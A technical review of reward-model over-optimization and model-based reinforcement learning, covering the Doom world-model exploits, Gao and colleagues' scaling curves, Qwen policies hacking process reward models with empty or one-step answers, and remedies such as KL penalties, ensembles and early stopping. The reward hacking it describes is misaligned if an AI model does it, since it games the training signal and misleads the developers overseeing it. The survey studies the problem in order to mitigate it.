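In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for a level of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room. The reward is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the level. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and fitted a dynamics model that predicted the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. They then trained a policy with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside the model.

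In some rollouts of early experiments, the agent moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from shooting. When a fireball started to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy's inputs included the dynamics model's internal state, and Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

They addressed this by making the simulation more random. The dynamics model outputs a probability distribution over next frames, and a temperature setting controls how much the samples vary.

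| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy was nearly perfect in the model but did slightly worse in the game than random play, which scored 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the policy survived longer in the game than in the model because the game's fireballs were more predictable than the model's.

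Exploitation explains only part of the gap at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never shot, so even a policy that stood still would have scored very well in the simulation. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer example of exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber also found the best temperature by testing policies in the real game, so the remedy still required real trials.

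### Reward models that stop learning

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained reward models on comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. They normally collected new comparisons as the policy improved. In one experiment they used only comparisons from the beginning of training, and the policies did poorly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley went on forever.

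The labels were correct, because in this experiment a program produced them from the game's real score. But they covered only the situations an early policy reached, and the reward model had learned only part of what the score rewards. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to continue during reinforcement learning.

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept the reward model fixed while they trained each policy to summarize Reddit posts. People preferred the largest policy's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length. But when the researchers optimized much harder against the same reward model, people tended to like the higher-scoring summaries less. Many of these over-optimized summaries ended with the same rude phrase.

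The critic who wanted annotators to mark bad words was puzzled that a fixed reward model had failed in 2017 but worked in 2020. Someone replied that the later success was due to the KL penalty, which the 2017 paper doesn't mention. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's earlier language-model code, which Gwern used for his music, already included a KL penalty. Better labels and larger reward models probably helped too.

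### Curves for the rise and fall of true reward

Finding the point where true reward starts to fall would take many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a policy against a smaller model's score, using best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

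Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The true reward, measured from its starting value, followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 responses. The gain at the peak is 1.25, and by d = 5 it is back to zero. Halving β doubles the peak gain to 2.5. For reinforcement learning, the peak is where log d = α/β − 1.

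Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started better. Its true reward still peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

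The gold model defined what was good, so the experiment doesn't capture the errors human judges can make about what they want. Gao and colleagues expected their policies to be too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

### Measurements since then

Over-optimization also occurs in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true reward and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods. Correcting for response length did not eliminate over-optimization and may have made it worse.

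The original curves don't show how far a policy can safely move with a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as a choice among responses whose true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

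where K is the KL divergence from the original policy, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.001, then 300,000 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations, and moving the policy further than 6.4 nats can't raise this limit. Doubling the comparisons raises the two figures only to 3.8 and 7.1.

To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward achievable with each reward model grew roughly with √log M, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. Plain log M fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. They selected or reweighted existing responses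 and did not train a policy, so nobody yet knows whether the formula holds for PPO or for gradients through the reward model.

Their proof also helps explain when more optimization does harm. It uses an ideal reward model that scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimizing harder against this model eventually stops helping but never lowers the expected true reward. In the example with equally good answers, the ideal model would score every answer 0 because the differences are noise. The expected true reward can therefore fall only if the reward model is too confident about outputs it has little evidence for.

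In May 2026, Gadetsky and colleagues reported testing their unsupervised process reward model by using it to train three language models on mathematics problems. They compared it with a supervised version trained on the same solutions with human labels for each step. Each policy had a limit of 532 training iterations.

| Policy | With the supervised reward model | With the unsupervised reward model |
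|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacking within 50 iterations | No hacking |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacking after several hundred iterations | No hacking |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacking at about 30 iterations | Hacking at about 100 iterations |

Policies trained on the supervised model collapsed into empty or nearly empty responses, which the model scored at about 0.65. Qwen2.5-7B, when trained on the unsupervised model, wrote a single correct step and stopped. For example, it rearranged an equation without solving it and received a score of 0.99. The training method scored a solution by roughly its worst step, so a solution with only one easy step could score highly.

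Gadetsky and colleagues then trained another reward model by ordinary supervised learning on labels from the unsupervised one. The empty responses disappeared, but the policy learned to put a whole solution into one long step. The type of hacking therefore seems to depend more on how the labels were distributed than on how the reward model learned from them.

If a policy started hacking, its reported accuracy comes from the last checkpoint saved before that point. In two cases, hacking began too early for the policy to be evaluated. Adding rewards from an exact checker on 10% of the data did not reliably help, and with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the supervised model, hacking began earlier than without the checker. The unsupervised model was still of some use as a reward. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three tests after training on it, compared with 43.2% after training only on the checker's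 rewards.

### Does access to the gradient make it worse?

Following a reward model's gradient is likely to exploit its errors far more than random search does. Suppose an image has 10,000 brightness values, and the reward model's error has a slope of either 0.1 or −0.1 with respect to each. Changing every value by 0.01 in the direction of the gradient raises the predicted reward by 10, though a person would hardly see the difference. Random changes of the same size typically alter the predicted reward by only 0.1, so no realistic amount of random sampling would produce the image that one gradient step does.

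This argument is strongest when every part of the output can change independently, as in Gwern's proposal to optimize a piece of music directly. But a policy's weights affect all its outputs at once, so the policy can't easily adjust every pixel of every image separately.

The counter-argument is that how far the policy moves matters more than the method used to move it. The score-function and pathwise gradients have the same average, so both push the policy toward the same predicted reward, including the parts that are wrong, though the pathwise gradient tends to do so faster. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their policy without gradients, using an evolutionary algorithm that saw only the final scores, and the policy still exploited its model.

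The FLUX.1-dev comparison by Shen and colleagues is probably the closest measurement. DRaFT-LV, which uses the reward model's gradient, and DanceGRPO, which does not, reached nearly the same predicted reward, and annotators rated similarly small shares of their images excellent. With 500 prompts, the difference between those shares could easily be chance, so the gradient did no detectable extra harm at the same predicted reward. But DRaFT-LV reached that reward much faster, so damage can appear much earlier in training.

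But KL divergence is an unreliable measure of that distance. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the true reward and to over-optimize. They point out that a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior greatly, while other changes add KL divergence without affecting the reward. When they compared the methods at the same predicted reward, the results were more similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Nobody seems to have published a conclusive test, which would train the same policy on the same reward model with both kinds of gradient and compare true rewards at several levels of predicted reward.

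### KL penalties

Stiennon and colleagues argue that a KL penalty keeps the policy from settling on a single kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model has seen. Both effects are plausible, but the measured benefit is smaller than the method's popularity suggests. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward at any given KL divergence was the same with and without the penalty, which only made the policy stop moving earlier, much like ending training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

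A weak penalty may also fail to stop the policy in time. Gadetsky and colleagues used a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 in all their runs, and several collapsed anyway. A strong penalty prevents good changes as well as bad ones. Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that a policy limited to 2 nats can't gain more than two standard deviations of true reward, however good the reward model is.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) modifies DPO to weight each recorded response by how likely the current policy is to produce it. In a summarization experiment with a gold reward model, this kept the KL divergence low and avoided over-optimization even when the ordinary penalty was weak. With a stronger penalty, the method moved the policy further than competing methods did and achieved better results. The weights can become very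 large, so the method caps them. Raising the cap increased both the win rate and the KL divergence.

### Ensembles and pessimism

An *ensemble* consists of several models trained separately for the same task. Averaging five models with independent errors would reduce the best-of-1,000 overestimate in the first example from 3.24 to 1.45. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the overestimate falls only to 2.51. The second figure is probably more realistic, because the models usually learn from the same comparisons and can all learn to favor long answers.

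A pessimistic method also penalizes disagreement among models. Suppose five models each score a familiar answer at 2, and score a strange one at 8, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The strange answer has the higher average, 3, but a method that uses the lowest score will choose the familiar one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that ensembles reduce the problem, while another study that Aouad and colleagues cite found that they do not eliminate it. Training and running five models takes about five times as much computation as one, and a pessimistic method can reject an unusual answer that is better.

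Disagreement can also guide which new labels to collect. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare the clips on which their ensemble disagreed most, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

Raising the temperature in Doom was a cruder way to be cautious with a dynamics model. It made the model's mistakes harder for the policy to rely on, but at 1.30 the simulation became so difficult that the score in the real environment fell again. According to *Panel Discussion*, a set of notes from the 2026 World Modeling Workshop, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called uncertainty estimates necessary and neglected, because any optimizer will exploit a model that makes only single predictions. However, the estimates have to be right about unfamiliar states, where they are hardest to test.

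### Short rollouts

If each simulated step has a 5% chance of reaching a state where the dynamics model is badly wrong, 23% of five-step rollouts will reach such a state, compared with 92% of 50-step rollouts. Short rollouts that start from recorded real states therefore give the policy fewer chances to exploit the model. In DynaWeb, rollouts of four or five steps worked best, while a rollout in the Doom model could last 2,100 steps.

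A critic can estimate the later consequences that a short rollout misses, but the policy can exploit the critic's errors too. At the same workshop, LeCun proposed planning in a hierarchy, with a few coarse steps at the top and fine detail only where necessary. An audience member objected that this doesn't help when a policy trains inside the model, because the model has to be accurate for every individual action. Shortening rollouts doesn't help with a reward model that scores a complete answer, because it has no rollout to shorten.

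### Fresh labels on the policy's outputs

New labels can correct the reward model where the policy has learned to exploit it. In the Pong experiment, the version that produced endless volleys was the normal method without continued labeling. Labeling for that project took fairly little time. People spent three to five seconds on a typical comparison, and between 30 minutes and five hours on each experiment with human feedback.

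Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate the benefit for language models. Suppose developers split a distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, is the gain from fresh labels. With illustrative values of β = 0.4 and d = 5, using two rounds instead of one adds 1.4 to the true reward, and using four adds 2.8. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula with repeated rounds, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. The formula also leaves α unchanged, so new rounds don't remove the ordinary noise that makes the winner's score too high.

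Gwern had less success with music. He let the policy move far from the original model so that it would produce adversarial tunes, then labeled them, hoping to improve the reward model. The policy kept producing new ones that differed only slightly from the old. A few labels may correct one mistake without teaching the reward model to avoid similar ones.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

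The developer can also measure the true reward at regular intervals on prompts kept out of training, and keep the checkpoint with the best result. The predicted reward can't be used to choose the checkpoint, as the gap in Munro's first experiment showed. Early stopping avoids the decline in true reward after its peak but doesn't raise the peak.

The effort needed to measure a policy's true reward depends on where that reward comes from. An exact checker can mark thousands of answers at every checkpoint, but human judgements are slow and noisy. If people prefer the policy's summaries 65% of the time at one checkpoint and 60% at the next, each checkpoint needs about 750 comparisons for the drop to be twice its standard error. Choosing the best of many checkpoints on a small sample also favors checkpoints that scored well by chance, so the final policy needs a separate test.

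Other measurements can show when to look more closely. In Gadetsky and colleagues' runs, predicted reward and KL divergence rose suddenly and response length dropped sharply when hacking began. A developer can track all three without labels. But the researchers saved a checkpoint only every 50 iterations, and one policy had already collapsed by iteration 30.

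## Costs and results compared with direct reinforcement learning

A learned model usually reduces the number of real trials needed, but it requires extra computation and memory and adds a component that can fail. Whether it is worthwhile depends mostly on how long a real trial takes, which may be a millisecond of computing for an arithmetic problem or weeks for a laboratory measurement.

### Real interactions needed

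Researchers have compared learned models with direct reinforcement learning for longest in control and games. In 2019, Janner and colleagues introduced MBPO, which starts from SAC, a model-free algorithm with a critic, and adds training data from short rollouts in learned dynamics models. On Ant, the simulated walking robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. In 2021, EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, beat the median human score on a standard set of Atari games after about two hours of play per game.

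Later results weakened both leads. By 2023, a model-free system called BBF had also reached human-level Atari scores with about two hours of play. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) tested MBPO on 15 simulated-body control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using the settings that had worked on Ant and similar robots. On six of the tasks, the policy did not improve at all when trained from scratch.

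Chang, Henaff and colleagues compared reinforcement learning methods on more than 50 control tasks in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Every method got one million real steps per task and ten runs. The Gym scores are relative to an older model-free algorithm, and the others are in thousands of points.

| Method | Use of a dynamics model | Gym robots | DeepMind Control | Humanoids without hands | Humanoids with hands |
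|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimbaV2 | None | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| MR.Q | Only to learn useful features | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| TD-MPC2 | Search before each action | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| BMPC | Search, which the policy also imitates | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | Search, with cautious critics | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

SimbaV2, which has no dynamics model, easily beat TD-MPC2 and BMPC on the Gym robots and roughly matched the best methods on DeepMind Control. A dynamics model made a large difference on the humanoids with hands, where MRS.Q, the method Chang and colleagues propose, scored three times as high as SimbaV2.

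MR.Q is an intermediate case. It learns to predict the next state only to give its critic better features, and never uses those predictions to simulate experience. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) refines this idea and reports better sample efficiency than both MR.Q and SimbaV2. Learning a dynamics model can therefore provide some of its benefit without producing simulated experience that a policy could exploit.

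*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) achieved the best result so far on a combination of DeepMind Control and the humanoids with hands, reaching the same score as BMPC with 57% fewer real steps. It averaged predictions from four dynamics models and over several rollout lengths, so that an error in any one prediction had little effect on planning. BMPC is also model-based, so the 57% measures improvement among model-based methods rather than the saving over direct reinforcement learning.

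A method that needs fewer real steps can still take longer to train. Suppose a model-free method needs a million steps and 0.01 seconds of computing for each, while a model-based one needs 400,000 steps and 0.03 seconds for each. In a simulator whose steps take almost no time, the model-free method finishes in 2.8 hours and the model-based one in 3.3. On a robot that takes 0.1 seconds per step, the times are 31 hours and 14 hours. The two methods take the same total time when a real step takes about 0.003 seconds.

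### Computation and memory

Search takes a lot of computation because it repeats the prediction for every candidate. The planner in TD-MPC2 and MRS.Q tests 512 three-step action sequences in each of six rounds of refinement. It therefore predicts about 9,200 steps to choose one action, whereas a policy network needs a single pass. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that MRS.Q needs much more computation than MR.Q, partly because it also maintains ten critics.

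Better planning need not lengthen training much, however. On one A100 graphics processor, Evers and colleagues' system took 47 minutes per 100,000 steps, compared with 45 for BMPC. Most of the training time went into replanning from old states to refresh the policy's targets. They found that one-eighth as many candidates were enough for this step, which offset the time added by the extra dynamics models.

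For language models, memory is often the tighter limit. The table shows estimated memory use for networks with seven billion parameters each. The estimates assume 2 bytes per parameter for a frozen network and 16 for one in training, which must also store gradients and optimizer state. They exclude memory for generating text and for intermediate values.

| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory |
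|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO on recorded preferences | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| GRPO with an exact checker | Policy | Reference | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference, reward model | 140 GB |
| PPO with an exact checker | Policy, critic | Reference | 238 GB |
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, critic | Reference, reward model | 252 GB |

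Replacing the reward model with a checker saves only 14 GB of memory, while dropping the critic, as GRPO does, saves 112 GB. A method that backpropagates through the reward model, such as GRADE, also has to store that model's intermediate values, which can need far more memory than its weights when the text is long.

### Variance and bias

The pathwise gradient has lower variance mainly over short rollouts, as in GRADE's film reviews, and its variance can explode over longer ones, as in PIPPS.

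Direct reinforcement learning has its own way of reducing variance. GRPO turns the rewards of a group of answers into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If four are right, the advantages are 1 and −1. A right answer is therefore reinforced more strongly when fewer answers in the group are right. If all eight are wrong, there is no gradient. For a policy that solves a problem 1% of the time, this happens in 92% of groups of eight.

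Bias is the more common problem with a learned model. Chang and colleagues measured one such bias by adding TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q without changing anything else, and MR.Q's Gym score fell from 1.46 to 0.67. Inaccurate dynamics can't explain the drop, because search also hurt MR.Q on a task where its predictions were more accurate than TD-MPC2's. When a simulated dog had to trot, MR.Q's predictions of the total reward were off by 3.3 points and TD-MPC2's by 69, yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 207 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 80.

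The critic appears to be the cause. Search chose the actions that went into the data, but the critic was trained on targets in which the policy chose the next action. The critic therefore had to estimate the value of actions that rarely appeared in its data, and its estimates were too high in nearly every environment. Also using search for the targets would remove the mismatch, but would take 256 times as many searches with the default settings. MRS.Q instead uses the lowest estimate from ten critics. With only two critics, its score fell by 0.63 on the Gym robots and by 0.40 on the humanoids with hands.

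### Final performance and stability

A perfect model does not guarantee a good result either. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one of ten actions leads forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding the right one if it looks three steps ahead, but a one in ten million chance if it looks ten steps ahead. The planner could have reached the goal by following an accurate critic one step at a time, so in this case the longer search makes the decision worse.

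The performance of model-based methods can depend heavily on the task. MBPO's synthetic data helped on the Gym robots but prevented learning on similar robots in DeepMind Control. Whether a remedy helps also depends on the task. Evers and colleagues penalized plans on which their models disagreed, but this improved results only on tasks that can end early, for instance when the robot falls. They switched the penalty off for the other tasks.

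Smoother training does not reliably mean a better policy. *SuperRL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined reinforcement learning with supervised examples. On LIMO, a set of 817 hard reasoning problems, the combination made the policy's entropy fluctuate less, reducing its variance from 0.83 to 0.49, but accuracy also fell from 44% to 37%.

### Finding out what went wrong

When direct reinforcement learning fails, a developer has to check the policy, the reward and, if there is one, the critic. With a learned model, the developer also has to check the model's training data, loss and rollouts, all of which change as the policy changes.

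MBPO's failures took years to diagnose, even though researchers could isolate the model's effect by switching it off. MBPO without its synthetic data is just SAC, which allowed *Stealing That Free Lunch* to identify the data as the cause of the failures. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) then limited every rollout to one predicted step, which ruled out errors that build up over a long rollout. Policies still failed, so the fault had to lie in the model's single-step predictions or in how the algorithm used them. Simple changes then fixed the failure on a representative task. A developer can follow the same procedure by removing the model, restoring it with one-step rollouts, and lengthening the rollouts only if that works.

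An exact checker makes debugging faster because the developer can rule out errors in a learned reward. The checker may still contain a bug, as in Gwern's experiment, where a rule about periods gave nearly every tune the same score.

### Why mathematics and code moved to exact checkers

Until about 2024, most reinforcement learning for language models used a learned reward model. For mathematics and code, developers have since moved to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code on tests. According to the usual account, given in *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025), training on human preferences reduced harmful answers but did little for complex reasoning, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 then showed how much GRPO combined with exact checks could improve that reasoning.

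A learned environment model helps little when the policy writes text. Text has no dynamics to learn, and the policy must write the whole solution either way, so a reward model could replace only the step that checks the solution. Checking a mathematics answer takes less computation than running a reward model.

The reward model would also make mistakes, which matter most on hard problems. Suppose it judges 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong answers correctly. If the policy solves 10% of problems, about a third of the answers that the reward model accepts are wrong. If the policy solves 1%, that share rises to 84%. In the PACS experiments, replacing the checker with a learned reward model lowered accuracy.

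Unlike a checker, a reward model has a gradient. But the gradient would have to pass through every token of a solution, and GRADE's continuations had at most 64 tokens, while a chain of reasoning can have thousands. So far there is no evidence that the gradient would be useful over that many tokens. A process reward model may still help when used alongside the checker, by showing which step went wrong.

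A checker is exact only about what it tests. A solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a program can pass ten tests and still fail on an input they don't cover. Checking can also be slow. If each test of a program takes an hour, a model that predicts the result becomes worth having.

### Where the true reward is missing or expensive

Some questions have a reference answer but no practical way to check a differently worded one. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers rewards based on how probable the policy considers the reference answer after its own reasoning. Write x for the question, z for the reasoning and a* for the reference answer. If the reward is log π(a*|x, z), the policy's gradient is

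E[log π(a*|x, z) ∇ log π(z|x) + ∇ log π(a*|x, z)]

The first term is a score-function gradient favoring reasoning that makes the reference answer likely. The second is ordinary supervised learning on that answer. The logarithm matters when the answer is very unlikely at first. If better reasoning raises its probability from one in 10 billion to one in 100 million, the absolute change is tiny, but the natural logarithm rises by 4.6.

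RLSR, the method in Wang and colleagues' paper, bases the reward on similarity to a human-written response instead. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt. A separate network turns each of these and the human-written response into vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Similar meanings should give a cosine near 1, so the policy can earn a high reward with different wording. However, a response with a wrong number may also score well if the rest of the text is the same.

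For matters of taste, such as which picture people prefer, a model of human judgement remains the only practical way to score millions of outputs. Learned models are also clearly useful for physical systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that model-based methods work better when real interaction is scarce or expensive, and that what the model learns can carry over to related tasks. The case for learned models is less clear-cut for agents that use websites. DreamGym's policies did best when most of the practice was simulated and the last 5,000 steps were real.

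### Does reinforcement learning generalize better than imitation?

Researchers have long disputed whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model something that supervised training can't. If it does, turning reinforcement learning into supervised learning has a hidden drawback.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) started the comparison between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on given answers and reinforcement learning (RL) with two tasks whose rules changed after training. In one, the model has to combine four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, the model follows directions through a city. It learned to answer with compass points such as "north" and then had to answer with turns such as "left". Each task had a text version and a version with images. The table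 shows success rates for the cards and per-step accuracy for navigation, both under the new rules.

| Task | Before further training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Every result got worse with fine-tuning and better with reinforcement learning. A model that has learned to answer "north" to everything will fail almost completely when the right answer is "left", and this probably happened in the text version of navigation. Chu and colleagues still needed some fine-tuning at the start, because without it the model's output format was too unstable for reinforcement learning to work.

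The comparison changed two things at once. Reinforcement learning used a different loss, and it trained on the policy's own attempts instead of fixed answers. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) proposes keeping the source of the data separate from the form of the supervision, which gives four combinations:

| Loss | Fixed answers from elsewhere | The policy's own recent outputs |
|---|---|---|
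| Likelihood of each answer | Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | On-policy supervised fine-tuning |
| Rewards or preferences | DPO on recorded pairs | Online DPO, PPO, GRPO |

Chu and colleagues compared the top-left cell with the bottom-right cell, which differ in both row and column. To find out which change matters, one has to compare cells within a single row or column.

### The same loss on different data

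Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, moved along the bottom row. They ask how training a reward model and then a policy could be better than training the policy on the preferences directly, since the reward model is trained only on recorded preferences and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgements. They prove that the two routes lead to the same policy if the optimization is exact and the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions.

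In practice, online training worked better than offline training when Swamy and colleagues taught Pythia language models to summarize Reddit posts. Both versions used the DPO loss and the same settings. The offline version trained on the recorded pairs. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same recorded pairs ranked them, and the best and worst became the new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version was clearly better. Online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline training, without any new human labels.

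Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly helped, so the advantage did not come simply from having more samples. The advantage also remained when all the preferences concerned summaries from a single policy, so it did not require varied training data for the reward model.

The remaining explanation is that checking is often easier than generating. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing the right direction at every square. A network can learn the simple checking rule from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that do well under such a rule. Two results support this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as large ones. An ordinary reward model also predicted unseen preferences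 better than the same network did when its score had to be a sum of token log-probabilities, as in DPO.

This is probably the best argument for a learned reward model where no checker exists, since it suggests that the same human labels give better results when they are used to train a reward model first. But the evidence comes from one task, and if the explanation is right, there should be no advantage where judging an output is as hard as producing it.

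*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) used the plain likelihood loss to train models to reason more briefly. When the examples came continually from the current policy, the reasoning became shorter and accuracy held. With fixed datasets, the reasoning became only slightly shorter and accuracy fell substantially. In *Towards On-Policy SFT*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also attribute most of the gap between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to reinforcement learning's use of the policy's own data. They rewrite the training answers to resemble what the model would have written, and adjust the loss accordingly. Their models generalized better than ones trained with DPO, and training took about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

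### Different losses on similar data

Other replies from 2026 dispute that fine-tuning is to blame. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that the outcome depends on optimization, data quality and the base model's ability, and that earlier comparisons did not separate these factors. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the fine-tuning data to close the gap in models that process images.

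The most detailed reply is by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the average on those tests from 33.8 to 43.8. It had used eight attempts per problem, whereas fine-tuning usually gets one answer, so they gave fine-tuning more data step by step:

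| Fine-tuning data | Examples | General reasoning compared with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per problem | About 15,000 | Clearly worse |
| As many correct answers as GRPO found | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| As many attempts as GRPO made, right and wrong | About 138,000 | About equal |
| The same number, 90% from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from a larger one | About 138,000 | Better |

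With one answer per problem, data from the GRPO-trained model worked better than data from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. This again suggests that examples work better when they are close to what the policy itself would write. Larger datasets also contained more of the rare solution methods, and Hou and colleagues think this is why the larger datasets helped.

Surprisingly, adding 98,000 wrong answers improved the result. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of them contain correct steps. A simpler explanation may be that fitting all of a model's outputs by likelihood, right and wrong alike, copies that model. Most of the data in the best mixture came from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved. The experiment therefore shows that a supervised loss can pass on the ability to generalize, but not that the ability could have been obtained without reinforcement learning.

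Some of the measured generalization may also come from better answer formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, Hou and colleagues report 9.2% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, 45.7% after GRPO and 1.1% after fine-tuning on Qwen3-14B's answers. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the scoring program probably couldn't read many of the fine-tuned model's answers. Wang and colleagues measured 44.0% for the same untrained model on the same test, close to Hou and colleagues' score after GRPO. GRPO may therefore have improved the model's formatting more than its reasoning. This test accounts for about three of the ten points in the average gain.

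RLSR uses the same human answers as fine-tuning but changes the loss and the source of the outputs. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, it raised the win rate of Qwen2.5-7B to 26.3%, compared with 21.0% for fine-tuning on the same data. Fine-tuning followed by RLSR reached 30.7%. But fine-tuning can be better where exact details matter. With another dataset, fine-tuning scored 65.2% on a coding test, while RLSR scored 56.7% or 62.8%, depending on which network measured similarity to the human answers.

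The source of the data seems to matter more than the loss. A policy can learn about as well from a supervised loss as from reinforcement learning if it has many examples that are close to what it already writes. Getting better such examples still requires a way to score the policy's attempts.

### Choosing a method

Problems that the policy never solves need a different source of examples. SuperRL uses reinforcement learning when at least one attempt at a problem earns a reward, and switches to supervised learning on a worked solution when all attempts fail. Liu and colleagues tested this on 35 combinations of five training sets and seven tests, and found that it beat plain reinforcement learning in 24 and did worse in ten. On a dataset of questions about tables, however, SuperRL scored 18.5%, while supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning scored 38.6%.

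The table lists common situations and the method that the evidence favors for each. The evidence is strongest for exact checkers and simulated control, and weakest for slow experiments, where few direct comparisons exist.

| True reward | Outputs | Horizon | Available data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and exact | Discrete, such as mathematics or code | One answer | Problems the policy sometimes solves | Direct reinforcement learning on the checker's rewards |
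| Cheap and exact | Discrete | One answer | Problems it never solves, with worked solutions | Supervised fine-tuning first, then direct reinforcement learning |
| Cheap, from a fast simulator | Continuous | Long | As much as needed | Model-free reinforcement learning with a critic |
| Cheap, from known rules or replayed recordings | A few discrete actions | Long | Games or recordings | Search or score every action, then train on the results |
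| Human taste | Continuous, such as images | Short | Preferences between outputs | Gradient through a reward model, with regular human checks |
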